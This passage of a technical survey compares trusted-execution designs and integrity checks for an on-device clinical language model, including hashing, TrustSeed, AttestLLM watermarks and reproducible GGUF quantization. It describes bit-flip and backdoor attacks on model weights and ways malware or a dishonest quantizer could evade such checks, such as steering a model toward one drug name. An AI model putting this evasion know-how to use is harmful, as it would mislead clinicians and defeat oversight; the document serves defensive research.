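VECODI in its present form could not run the clinic's model. Like APEX, it must run without interruption, which would take minutes for a whole note. The bedside device also has several cores, so another core could read or change the model while the memory is open.

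### Checking a model's signature inside the secure world

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) deals with devices that start without an internet connection, so no outside party can check evidence before sending a key. The device itself stores the key and checks the signature. The prototype runs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots and cameras. Its secure world uses OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for trusted applications.

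OP-TEE has neither the usual C library nor Linux's system calls, so developers normally have to rewrite an AI program for it. To avoid this, Vandenberghe and colleagues compile the model into WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that a virtual machine executes. One trusted application contains this virtual machine, the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR). The model's distributor prepares the device in four steps:

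1. It generates a key pair for signing trusted applications and builds the public key into the OP-TEE image.
2. It signs the image with the device's secure boot key and installs it along with the trusted application.
3. It generates a secret key and burns it into the chip's fuses, where only the secure world can read it.
4. It compiles the model, signs it and encrypts it with a key derived from the secret one.

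The device receives the encrypted file over a network or on a storage device. At each start, a program in the normal world copies the file into memory that both worlds can read. The trusted application checks the signature with the distributor's public key, derives the decryption key from the fuses, decrypts the model and runs it in WAMR. The encryption also detects changes to the file, so malware cannot alter it bit by bit and learn about the weights from how the results change.

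Because the compiled file contains both the model and the code that calculates its output, a single signature covers both. This prevents an attacker from swapping the weights and keeping the code, but it also prevents the clinic from doing so. The described process has no version counter, so the normal world could supply an older file with a valid signature. The device also produces no evidence for the hospital. The signature check protects the hospital only if the hospital knows that the device runs the genuine OP-TEE, and it has to rely on secure boot for that.

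In a test with MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition model, inference in the secure world took 5.6% longer than the same WebAssembly code on Linux, but ordinary compiled code on Linux was about twice as fast as either. In a set of general calculations, WAMR slowed the program by 22% within the secure world, while moving ordinary code from Linux to the secure world slowed it by only 2.6%. Using WebAssembly therefore slowed the program more than the protection did. Vandenberghe and colleagues left decryption and the signature check out of these tests. A separate test showed that decryption time grows in proportion to file size for files of up to 10 MB, but the clinic's model is almost 500 times that size.

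They also found several practical problems:

- OP-TEE could not load MobileNetV2 as an ordinary trusted application, because the program was about 15 MB in size. The WebAssembly version worked, but WAMR takes memory from outside the trusted application's own share, which leaves less for others.
- OP-TEE allows each trusted application only one thread, so the model cannot use several processor cores at once. Wang and colleagues solved this in TZ-LLM by pairing each thread in the secure world with one in the normal world, which Linux schedules.
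- The tool that converts models to C code supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models.
- WebAssembly's standard interface for machine learning expects a separate inference program, which someone would have to adapt to OP-TEE.
- The design cannot use the Jetson's graphics processor.

### Shielding only part of a network

Many earlier designs avoid the shortage of secure memory by dividing the network. The secure world holds the layers or weights that would be most useful to a thief, and the rest stay in the normal world, where an accelerator can process them. Some designs scramble the exposed weights. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker with a similar public model can overcome this scrambling, and that most such methods do not work with quantized weights.

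Splitting a model so that its secret weights stay hidden does not show that the result is correct. Suppose the secure world contains only the last three layers of the clinic's model and calculates the output from intermediate numbers supplied by the normal world. If malware has changed the earlier layers or supplied numbers from another patient's record, the last three layers process those numbers as usual. A measurement of the secure world would still match its reference value, because nothing there has changed. Kiri and colleagues compare four earlier systems for TrustZone and find that all protect the model from direct copying, but none lets a verifier detect a forged result.

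VECODI also divides the model, but it protects both parts from changes. It encrypts the last three layers of the test network and leaves the others readable by anyone. The hash check covers all the layers, and the whole network runs in the same closed environment. If the clinic's model has public weights, its publisher could use the same method without the encryption.

### How much code to trust

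The designs differ greatly in how much of their code runs in the secure world. Kiri and colleagues would have needed 34,865 lines of code there, mostly from a neural network library, if they had put the whole inference program in the secure world. VECODI needs 1,523, about 96% fewer. These lines work with any model and sensor, so a manufacturer could examine them just once.

The reduction applies only to the safety of the device's keys and other secure services. As with any proof of execution, a correct output still depends on the inference code, so that code is part of the TCB for output correctness wherever it runs.

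Wang and colleagues run llama.cpp in the secure world, next to an operating system of about 17,000 lines. To limit the risk, they give llama.cpp no access to the memory of other trusted applications, so an attacker who took it over could leak the model and falsify notes but not obtain the device's other secrets. In AgenTEE, the realm's isolation serves the same purpose. Vandenberghe and colleagues treat the compiled model as potentially harmful and rely on WAMR to confine it. For the hospital, whose main concern is the accuracy of the notes, the quality of the inference program remains the weak point in all four approaches.

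### The four prototypes compared

| | TZ-LLM | AgenTEE | VECODI | WebAssembly design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Orange Pi 5 Plus with 16 GB of memory | Radxa Rock 5B with a substitute for CCA | NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q microcontroller | NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin |
| Largest model tested | Llama 3 8B, 7.9 GB | Llama 3.2 1B, 773 MB | Small ResNet, 76 KB | MobileNetV2, about 14 MB |
| Inside the protected area | llama.cpp, weights and intermediate results; the NPU during protected jobs | Agent, inference engine and applications, each in its own realm | Sensor code, inference code and model | WAMR and the compiled model |
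| Evidence for another party | None | A token for each realm | A signed proof for each result | None |
| Delivery and check of the model | Encrypted file; checksums during loading | Owner sends it after checking the realm's token | Installed beforehand; hash check when the environment is created | Encrypted file; signature check in the secure world |
| Must be free of flaws | Secure operating system, llama.cpp, small NPU driver | CCA hardware and firmware, software in the realm | Secure-world code, and the inference code for a correct result | OP-TEE and WAMR |
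| Cost against unprotected inference | First token 5.2–28.3% later, text 1.3–4.9% slower | Less than 5.15% per query | 0.07%, or about 20% with the proof | 5.6% against WebAssembly on Linux; half the speed of ordinary code |

The percentages are not comparable because each group chose a different baseline, so it is more useful to compare how well the designs meet the hospital's needs. Only AgenTEE and VECODI produce evidence for someone outside the device. AgenTEE's tokens identify the software in a realm, while VECODI's proof applies to a particular result. Of the two, only VECODI uses a chip that is on sale. TZ-LLM is the only design that has run a model the size of the clinic's.

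Of the four prototypes, only TZ-LLM uses an accelerator, and its speed depends on that NPU. Abdollahi and colleagues expect an extension of CCA to let realms use accelerators. An accelerator is also one more component the hospital has to trust. Wang and colleagues assume that the NPU hardware works as specified, and measuring llama.cpp would not reveal a fault in that hardware.

All four groups exclude physical attacks, a more serious omission for a bedside computer than for a server in a locked room. TrustZone does not require the device to encrypt its memory, so someone who steals a running device may be able to read the weights from the memory chips. VECODI's model encryption protects the copy in permanent storage, but not the data in working memory during a run. Wang and colleagues expect future chips with memory encryption to reduce the problem.

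A clinic may not be allowed to install any of these designs on the devices it already has, because a trusted application usually needs the approval of the company that controls the secure world. Vandenberghe and colleagues give the model's distributor the device's secure boot key and access to its fuses, which is possible with a development board but not with an ordinary phone. Each group tested only one type of board. Wang and colleagues examined the open-source driver of a Qualcomm NPU and concluded that their way of splitting the driver would work there too, but they have not built it.

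## Prototypes that check the weights at loading and during execution

Because running a whole model in protected memory adds a lot of overhead, some research designs leave the runtime and weights in ordinary memory and use protected software only to check that the weights are still correct. This is difficult because the weights of the clinic's model fill about 5 GB, and an attacker may need to change only a tiny part of them.

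### Hashing all the weights

The simplest check is to hash the whole file and compare the result with the reference value. *meh-ssl*, a user-submitted entry in a public benchmark collection, gives a SHA-256 rate of 1.23 GB per second for the RockPro64, a small board with an Arm Cortex-A72 processor. At that rate, hashing the clinic's 4.9 GB file takes 4.0 seconds.

This figure is probably the total for the board's six threads, each hashing separate data. SHA-256 combines each block of a file with the result for the block before it, so several threads cannot split the work of computing one hash. If the threads were equally fast, a single one would need about 24 seconds. Six threads can finish in 4 seconds only if the publisher signs hashes of separate parts of the file, as the OMS library allows.

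On the board that Wang and colleagues used for TZ-LLM, storage reads at 2 GB per second, so loading 4.9 GB takes about 2.5 seconds. A loader that hashed each part while reading the next would start the model roughly 1.5 seconds later than one without a check. This is only an estimate because the two boards have different processors, but it suggests that one full hash per start is practical.

Repeating the hash during execution is harder to justify. A check before every note would occupy all the processor cores for 4 seconds each time, and malware could still alter the weights between the check and their use. Hashing a random tenth of the file would take 0.4 seconds but would detect a single altered bit only one time in ten.

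### How little an attacker has to change

An attacker can flip bits in a model's weights without write access to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Other methods disturb the processor's voltage or aim a laser at the chip.

Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, measured how much damage a few bit flips can do. They used 30 sample texts to calculate how strongly a model's error depends on each weight, then flipped the most significant bit of the most influential weights. Three flips reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, from 94% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In GPT-2 Medium, a small text generator, one flip raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, from 37.7 to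 7.32 × 10^44.

The clinic's model is probably less fragile. A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, which limits how far one bit flip can move a weight, although a flip in a block's scale changes every weight in that block. Staff would also notice if the device started to produce gibberish.

Alsharkawy and colleagues also inserted a backdoor into GPT-2 XL by altering 2% of its weights, using only 15 examples. The altered model always gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on other inputs did not change, which makes the backdoor harder to notice.

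### Hashing on a graphics processor

Servers usually run large models on a GPU but hash them on the main processor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead hashes them on the GPU while the model loads. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, and each GPU thread hashes one block. The threads then hash the results in pairs until one value, the root of a Merkle tree, remains. The clinic's file would produce about 600,000 blocks and need 20 rounds of pairing. The GPU also checks the publisher's signature, which has to cover the root instead of an ordinary hash of the file.

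A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one block before hashing would temporarily double the model's memory use. Sentry's fastest version hashes the layers in place. For GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB in Sentry's tests, this required 54 MB of extra memory. Another version also produces a hash for each layer, so a user can tell which one has changed.

Gan and Ghodsi report that an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, hashed GPT2-XL with SHA3 up to 269 times faster than a 64-core AMD CPU. With SHA-256, the speedup was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The comparison favours the GPU because the baseline hashed each model in a single sequence, which left most of the 64 cores idle.

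Most of this gain would not carry over to the bedside device. Even if a GPU hashed the clinic's file instantly, the device would still need 2.5 seconds to read it from storage, so it could save at most the 1.5 seconds estimated above. GPU hashing would help more with repeated checks, when the weights are already in memory. Sentry currently requires an NVIDIA GPU, and Gan and Ghodsi tested it on four workstation and data centre GPUs but no edge device. All four produced identical hashes, because hashing uses whole-number arithmetic without rounding.

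Sentry is designed to detect changes made to the model before it reaches GPU memory, and it assumes the user's own machine is secure. Malware that controlled the bedside device's operating system could skip the check and report success. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar design for Intel GPUs, with a command that repeats the check at set intervals, such as every 30 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara plan to add hardware attestation through TDX Connect, an Intel technology that will bring a GPU into a protected virtual machine. Their table of capabilities does not yet list hardware attestation or tamper-proof verification as available.

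### Checking the weights through a calculation

A language model uses most of its weights for every token, so altering a weight usually changes the numbers the model calculates. TrustSeed, by Alsharkawy and colleagues, relies on this to check a model with one short inference instead of a full hash.

Earlier researchers had tried fixed test inputs that react strongly to small changes in the weights. An attacker who learns these inputs can store the correct answers and return them from an altered model. TrustSeed prevents this by temporarily altering the model itself in a way the attacker cannot predict. The hospital's server, which has its own copy of the clinic's model, would carry out the check as follows:

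1. **Request.** The server chooses a random token and a random seed, a number from which both sides can derive the same random choices. It sends them over an encrypted connection to the device's TEE.
2. **Alteration.** The TEE uses the seed to select some of the weights and changes each by a relative amount. The server makes the same changes to its own copy.
3. **Inference.** Both run the altered model once on the token.
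4. **Response.** The TEE hashes the output of the last hidden layer together with the probabilities for the next token, signs the hash and sends it to the server.
5. **Comparison.** The server compares this hash with its own. The TEE reverses the changes so that the device can write notes again.

The changes are relative so that they don't overwrite an attacker's alteration of the same weight. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that altering about 700 weights was enough to make the model's output differ from the original output in at least 30% of its bits in 1,000 runs. Altering more weights hardly increased this share. Two unrelated outputs would differ in about 50% of their bits.

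### Single-bit detection in TrustSeed's tests

Alsharkawy and colleagues tested TrustSeed's sensitivity by flipping the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each test 1,000 times. The check detected one flip in about 70% of the runs and reached 100% only with seven flips. These results do not support, as a general claim, the statement in the paper's abstract that TrustSeed reliably detects "even single-bit alterations". They fit a simple model in which each flip independently escapes detection with a probability of 0.3. All seven flips would then escape with a probability of 0.3^7, or about once in 4,600 runs.

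The misses may occur because processing one token doesn't use all the weights. For example, the model stores a separate row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and a test with one token may not use the rows for other tokens. If so, repeated checks with different tokens would find more of the flips, but the paper contains no test of this.

The claim about single bits is based on a different experiment, the attack on GPT-2 Medium described above. In that attack, the researchers flipped the bit that would do the most damage, which made the model useless. TrustSeed detected this flip, the three flips in RoBERTa and all the backdoors they tested, including the one that altered 2% of GPT-2 XL. So it can detect attacks that severely damage a model or change many of its weights. It misses about three in ten random single flips, and a missed flip may still affect the model's output on other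 text.

### How much faster TrustSeed is

In its best result, TrustSeed was 127 times as fast as hashing the whole model, for GPT-2 XL on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3090. On the Jetson AGX Orin, an edge computer with its own GPU, it was 11.6 times as fast for RoBERTa and 30 times as fast for GPT-2 XL. On the smaller Jetson Orin Nano, it was 11 times as fast for RoBERTa and 7 times as fast for GPT-2 Medium. Alsharkawy and colleagues attribute the differences to the stronger GPU, which can perform more of the inference in parallel. A bedside device that runs its model on a CPU would probably gain less. The researchers did not compare TrustSeed with hashing on a GPU, which might have reduced TrustSeed's advantage.

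### What the hospital would need for TrustSeed

TrustSeed requires the verifier to hold a complete copy of the model and run it for every check. The verifier's result must also match the device's exactly. Different processors or software versions may round intermediate results differently, and even the smallest difference produces an unrelated hash, so the verifier would reject a genuine model. Alsharkawy and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The hospital could avoid it by keeping a reference device of the same type, with the same software, in its server room.

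If the device instead sent the numbers themselves and the server accepted small differences, attackers could hide alterations within the tolerance. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for verifying language model inference, the earlier method TOPLOC relies on fingerprints of the last layer and misses attacks that preserve the final activations, such as small edits to the weights. TensorCommitments competes with TOPLOC, so its assessment is not independent, but the result is a reason to keep TrustSeed's comparison exact.

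Malware can also try to pass the check with the correct weights, because it can read the altered weights in ordinary memory. Alsharkawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could transfer the alterations to a clean copy of the model and calculate the right answer there. They expect the server's time limit to expose this attack, but they do not specify the limit or test the attack.

A faster attack seems possible, in which malware restores the original weights just for the check. RATA detects this trick in program memory. A backdoor that alters 2% of the clinic's weights affects about 100 MB. Copying that much within memory takes a fraction of a second, so a time limit that allows for ordinary network delays might not reveal the attack. To detect it, the TEE would need a record like RATA's for the weights.

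### Watermarks in the weights

Another group of designs hides a watermark in the weights and checks for it. DeepAttest, which Chen, Fu and colleagues published in 2019, embeds a device-specific watermark in some of a neural network's weights. Code inside Intel's SGX, a TEE for PC and server processors, reads the watermark, and the device runs only models that have the right one. Alsharkawy and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the other weights without affecting the watermark. DeepAttest also embeds the watermark while training the network from scratch, which is impractical for a large language model.

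Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, adapt the idea to language models with up to 15 billion parameters on Arm devices. They want to stop resellers from replacing the model that a manufacturer has installed. The manufacturer gives every layer a share of a secret bit string, which for a 32-layer model has 640 bits, or 20 per layer on average. Layers with larger activations get fewer bits, because changing them would reduce the model's accuracy more. The manufacturer then adjusts each layer to minimize this sum:

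|W(M′(A)) − B| + α ||M′ − M||²

A is the layer's input for a set of secret test sentences, M is the original layer and M′ is the adjusted one. The secret matrix W converts the layer's output into bits, and B contains the target bits. The second term keeps the adjusted weights close to the original ones, and α sets the strength of this term. Quantization weakens the watermark, so the manufacturer repeats the adjustment afterwards.

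The device stores the inputs A in encrypted form, which makes it possible to check a layer without running the ones before it. In the prototype, the checks take place in an enclave, a small virtual machine protected by Android's hypervisor, pKVM. The enclave has 512 MB of memory, far more than the 10 to 32 MB that Zhang and colleagues give as typical for TrustZone. A check takes place as follows:

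1. After a set number of tokens, 100 by default, a timer in the enclave starts a check, and the enclave selects some of the layers at random.
2. The operating system copies these layers into the enclave.
3. The enclave decrypts the stored inputs, runs each layer on them and calculates the bits.
4. If every bit is correct, inference continues. If one is wrong, the device resets.

The watermark reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the perplexity of 4-bit models by 0.62% on average. But the adjusted weights no longer match the hash that the model's developer signed, and each device-specific watermark produces a different file. If the clinic's device used AttestLLM, its manufacturer would have to add the watermark before signing the weights.

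AttestLLM slowed text generation by 9.3% on average for 4-bit models and by 8.3% for 8-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues report that this is 62 times less overhead than the best earlier method, which divides the model into pieces and runs them one after another inside the TEE, increasing the time per token by 473% and 626%. They excluded DeepAttest from the comparison because it was designed for SGX. TZ-LLM, which protects the whole model and can use the accelerator, slowed text generation by less than 5%. Although the devices and baselines differ, checking samples of the weights does not clearly add less overhead than protecting all of them.

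### The chance of missing an altered layer

AttestLLM checks only some of the layers each time, so an altered one can escape. Zhang and colleagues give the probability that it does:

P = (C(n − t, k) / C(n, k))^r

Here n is the number of layers, t the number the attacker has altered, k the number the enclave checks per round, and r the number of rounds. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of n. The fraction is the probability that one round selects only unaltered layers, and raising it to the power r gives the probability that all r rounds do.

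For the clinic's model, n is 32. AttestLLM checks four layers per round in a model of this size. If the attacker has altered one layer, the probability of missing it in one round is

C(31, 4) / C(32, 4) = 31,465 / 35,960 = 0.875

The probability is 1.07% after 34 rounds and falls below 1%, to 0.93%, after 35. Those 35 rounds take 1,750 tokens with a check every 50 tokens, or 3,500 with the default of every 100.

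| Altered layers out of 32 | Missed in one round | Missed in ten rounds | Rounds needed to fall below 1% | Tokens at one round per 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 35 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 76.2% | 6.6% | 17 | 850 |
| 4 | 56.9% | 0.36% | 9 | 450 |

Zhang and colleagues use examples with four altered layers, where ten rounds are enough to detect the change. If an attacker alters only one layer, ten rounds fail to detect it about a quarter of the time. If a clinical note has 300 tokens and the enclave checks every 50, an alteration to one layer has a 45% chance of still being undetected when the note is finished. The hospital would therefore have to hold back notes until enough further checks had passed.

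Checking the layers in random order without repeating any would cover all 32 in eight rounds, or 400 tokens. However, malware that saw which layers the enclave had already checked could alter those layers without detection until the next cycle began.

The formula also applies only if an altered layer always fails its check. Altered layers did always fail in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but they had retrained those layers on another dataset, which changes many weights. They did not test single flipped bits, and a small alteration could leave all 20 or so bits of a layer's watermark intact. Hashing the selected layers instead would reveal any change in them without modifying the published weights. Four layers of the clinic's model take up about 0.6 GB, which the RockPro64 would hash in half a second.

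### The trusted operating system

The sampling is useful only if the layers copied into the enclave are the ones the runtime uses. A reseller could keep the genuine model for the checks and run another one for the user. To prevent this, the hypervisor monitors the language model program's memory and stops execution if anything changes it. But Zhang and colleagues trust the operating system to report which parts of memory hold the weights, even though the attacker has physical possession of the device.

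Secure boot can partly justify this assumption, because it keeps a reseller from installing a modified kernel. But malware that took over the genuine kernel after startup could point the hypervisor to the genuine model while llama.cpp used an altered copy. Every round would then pass, however many layers the enclave checked.

AttestLLM also sends no evidence outside the device, since it only blocks inference locally. The hospital's server would need a signed report from the enclave to take the result into account.

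### Checks built into the accelerator

All of these checks leave intervals when the weights are not checked. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose to close these gaps by authenticating the weights as the accelerator reads them. Their design hides short authentication codes, which depend on a secret key, in the 4-bit weights. The quantization tool inserts the codes while it chooses how to round the weights, which keeps the loss of accuracy small. The codes form a chain, so the accelerator can verify them in a single pass. It starts calculating after a partial check but holds back the results until the full check succeeds.

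SILK also protects data that changes during inference, including the activations and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Neither a hash of the model file nor a watermark covers this data, and malware could alter it to falsify a note without changing the weights.

Qi and colleagues report that perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average for the 4-bit models they evaluated. The method added 0.2% to the size of the weights, which would be about 10 MB for the clinic's model. In one configuration, reading the weights of a half-billion-parameter model took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with a conventional design that uses separate authentication codes, but SILK's checking circuit was 28% larger. An existing bedside device could not use the method, because the circuit has to be part of the chip. The tool that quantizes the model also needs the key,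 so the clinic's file would have to come from a party that shares a key with the device.

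## Whether a compressed model file can be traced to the signed original

All the checks described so far compare the weights on a device with a reference value. For the clinic's model, that value usually comes from whoever made the 4.9 GB quantized file, while the developer signed only the 16 GB original. The hospital therefore also needs evidence that the small file is a faithful conversion of the large one.

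*PRISM* (2026) used GGUF versions of seven language models, six from third parties and only one from the model's developer. Some developers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models, so IBM can vouch for both the original and the quantized version.

When a third party compresses the model, its signature on the compressed file does not show that the file came from the signed original, because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantizer can sign a doctored file just as validly as an honest one. Repeating the conversion and comparing the files can expose the alteration, but only if an honest conversion from the same inputs always produces the same bytes.

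### How a quantizer chooses the numbers it stores

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give what they believe is the first formal description of llama.cpp's main quantization method outside its source code. The method is known as k-quants, and Q4_K_M is one of its variants. It groups the weights into superblocks of 256. In the 4-bit format, a superblock consists of eight blocks of 32 weights, and each block has its own scale and minimum:

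weight ≈ code × scale + minimum

Suppose the weights in one block range from −0.30 to 0.45. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, with 15 steps between them, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.113 lies 8.26 steps above the minimum, so the quantizer stores the code 8. The runtime reconstructs the weight as 8 × 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.10.

A scale that covers the whole range is not always the best. If only one weight is as large as 0.45 and all others are below 0.30, a scale of 0.04 represents the others more accurately, at the cost of a larger error for the outlier. The quantizer therefore searches for a good scale in each block:

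1. It calculates a first scale and minimum from the range of the weights, along with the resulting error.
2. It changes the scale slightly and assigns a code to every weight.
3. It uses a formula to find the scale and minimum that fit these codes best.
4. It keeps the new values if their error is lower than the best so far, then tries the next change.

For many formats, the error is a weighted sum of squares:

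error = Σ importance × (weight − (code × scale + minimum))²

By default, the quantizer derives the importance of each weight from the weights themselves. A publisher can instead supply a calibration file (an importance matrix, or imatrix) of statistics from running the original model on sample texts. Finally, the quantizer also compresses the scales and minimums, and recalculates the codes from the compressed values.

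The simpler 8-bit format Q8_0 does not use this search.

### Why the same inputs can give different files

A processor can calculate a × b + c by multiplying, rounding the product, adding c and rounding again, or by using a fused instruction that performs both operations and rounds only once. Replacing the separate operations with the fused instruction is called floating-point contraction, and the compiler decides whether to do it.

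The effect is easy to see on an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits. With a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = 0.0053, the two methods give different answers:

- **Separate:** 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61. Adding 0.0053 gives 5.6153, which rounds to 5.62.
- **Fused:** 5.6088 + 0.0053 = 5.6141, which rounds to 5.61.

If this sum is the error of a new scale and the best error so far is 5.62, the quantizer adopts the new scale when it uses the fused calculation and keeps the old one when it uses the separate calculation. The scale written to the file therefore differs, and some of the block's codes may differ too. Real processors keep more digits, so this is rare in any one block, but a large model has hundreds of millions of blocks.

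Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an Apple M4, which is an Arm processor, and on an x86 computer. On each machine, ten runs of the same program produced the same file. Between the machines, the standard builds of llama.cpp produced different files in three of four formats, all except Q8_0. The Arm compiler fuses multiplication and addition into one instruction by default, whereas the standard x86 build uses a basic instruction set that lacks the fused instruction. When they compiled llama.cpp with the setting -ffp-contract=off, all four formats matched.

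The setting had no measurable effect on quality. The 4-bit model's perplexity was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference about as large as the measurement error. Liu and Tsai measured quality for only one model in one format.

A developer had already reported the cause in July 2026 and proposed making the setting part of llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September. The project had earlier accepted a change for people who want to verify the program itself. bmwiedemann (2025) explains in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that compiling llama.cpp on different machines produced different programs because the compiler adapted the code to the processor it was running on. The change turns off this adaptation when the person compiling the program asks for a reproducible build, but it does not make Arm and x86 versions round in the same way.

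### What publishers disclose about their files

A build is reproducible if independent parties who compile the same source code get the same bytes. Developers of Linux distributions have worked towards this for about a decade. Liu and Tsai cite a reproducibility rate of about 96.9% for the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used distribution, on x86. Debian's developers achieve this partly by removing irrelevant differences, such as timestamps and file paths, and recording the environment in which they built each package.

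Removable differences also occur in Debian's llama.cpp package. Reinholdtsen (2026), in *Bug#1113813*, refers to one in the manual page of a benchmarking tool, where it cannot affect any calculation. The quantized files that Liu and Tsai compared differed in their scales and codes, so a verifier cannot simply ignore those differences.

To find out how much publishers disclose, the researchers started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no model weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers examined one file from each repository, preferably the Q4_K_M version, downloading only the first 8 to 16 MB, where GGUF keeps its metadata. They also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models.

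Re-deriving a file requires the full-precision weights, the calibration file if the publisher used one, the llama.cpp release, and the build environment. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories, or 75%. This is an upper estimate, because the parent model's weights were counted as sufficient for models that had been trained further. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of these came from two publishers who use standard templates.

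No repository recorded the compiler, the processor type and the contraction setting, and GGUF has no standard field for them. Liu and Tsai therefore conclude that none of the 198 repositories can be re-derived from recorded inputs.

This figure is not comparable with Debian's 96.9%, because Debian's tests compile each package twice and compare the results, whereas the survey of GGUF files checked only what publishers disclosed. A missing record of the environment may also be harmless. For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai have not shown that the environment affects the result, mostly because the files use formats that skip the usual search for scales. A verifier who lacks the record can also guess the environment and confirm the guess if the rebuilt file's hash matches.

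### Rebuilding published files

The researchers tested this on four of the repositories, all from the third-party publisher bartowski. They contain Qwen models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, bartowski provides a 16-bit GGUF file, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release number, which is more than most publishers disclose. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions of each, eight files in total. Their detailed results give the following numbers of exact matches:

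| Build of llama.cpp | With the information on the model card | With the publisher's recipe as well |
|---|---|---|
| x86, standard or with contraction off | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Arm, standard | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Arm, contraction off | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe specifies the format of each tensor, or array of weights. "Q4_K_M" is only the name of a preset, which a publisher can depart from. In the three smaller models, bartowski kept certain tensors at 32 bits and stored others in 5, 6 or 8 bits, so 75 to 100 tensors per model differed from the preset. The model card did not list these choices, but the researchers could read them from the published file.

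On x86, the recipe was the only missing information, since the standard build does not use fused instructions. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter model that bartowski offers. None matched when they used only the preset's name, but all 23 matched when they used the recipe. They also reproduced an IBM Granite model that bartowski had quantized with a newer release, which makes it less likely that the matches depend on one model family. The matches still come from one publisher, whose repositories Liu and Tsai call best cases, and from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Their paper is a preprint, but they have released their repository list and scripts so that others can repeat the work.

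On Arm, two Q8_0 files each failed because of a single tensor. The tensor contained all-zero blocks, for which the two processor types store different codes with the same meaning. An exact comparison rejects such a file even though its weights have the same values.

The third failure on Arm, and the only one on x86, was the 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six combinations of compiler, processor and contraction setting, and the best reproduced only 170 of 339 tensors. In a separate test with a smaller model and the same release, four rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. A hospital in this position could not tell whether someone had doctored the file or the publisher had used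 a different computer.

The researchers also could not reproduce the calibration file exactly. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, they used the same sample texts and the same llama.cpp release as the publisher. All 186 entries matched the publisher's token counts, but none matched its values exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet quantizing the model with their own calibration file changed 141 of 335 tensors. Re-derivation therefore requires the publisher's original calibration file, and a successful match doesn't show that the publisher calculated that file honestly.

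The comparison also starts from bartowski's 16-bit GGUF file, not the developer's released weights, so someone has to check that conversion too. Liu and Tsai did so for one repository and reproduced the 16-bit file exactly. For the quantized files, they compared only the weights, because the quantizer writes a local file path into the metadata. If a publisher had put a doctored chat template into the 16-bit file, a rebuild would copy it and the weights would still match. The hospital would have to compare the template with the developer's own.

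### Why a near match is not enough

It seems reasonable to accept a rebuilt file that differs slightly from the published one, since an honest rebuild introduces only small differences. In Liu and Tsai's 4-bit test file, contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Changing one code by one step moves a weight about 20 times as far. Liu and Tsai measured how many such changes a statistical test could detect.

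If the verifier knew which kinds of computer the publisher had used, the test detected random one-step changes once they affected 0.02% of the weights. If the verifier had to allow for all the environments in the study, the threshold rose to about 0.2%, so an attacker could hide almost two million random changes in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A deliberate attack needed far fewer changes. The researchers changed codes in the row of weights for one word, using only changes too small for the test to detect. Given the prompt "the opposite of hot is", the altered model's most likely next word became "hot". The method also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. An attacker could use this method to favour one drug name over another in the clinic's notes. Checks that tolerate small errors, such as the per-layer error limits in Sharif's lifecycle draft, could miss such a change, so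 Liu and Tsai accept only exact matches.

### What the quantizer would have to sign

They propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs along with the result. An OMS signature covers the files in a release but does not state which of them went into the conversion. The manifest would contain five kinds of information:

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | Connects the quantized file to its source |
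| Format of each tensor | The name of the preset does not determine it |
| Hash of the calibration file | Other people may be unable to recompute the file |
| llama.cpp release, compiler settings and processor type | They can change the scales and codes |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The quantizer copies them into the new file |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion from the manifest and publish a signed match or mismatch in a transparency log. Users would look up the result instead of rebuilding the file. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file, as long as users check the log before installing the model. The tool ggufpacker, which Liu and Tsai mention, already records the inputs of the files it makes and confirms on several machines that the results match.

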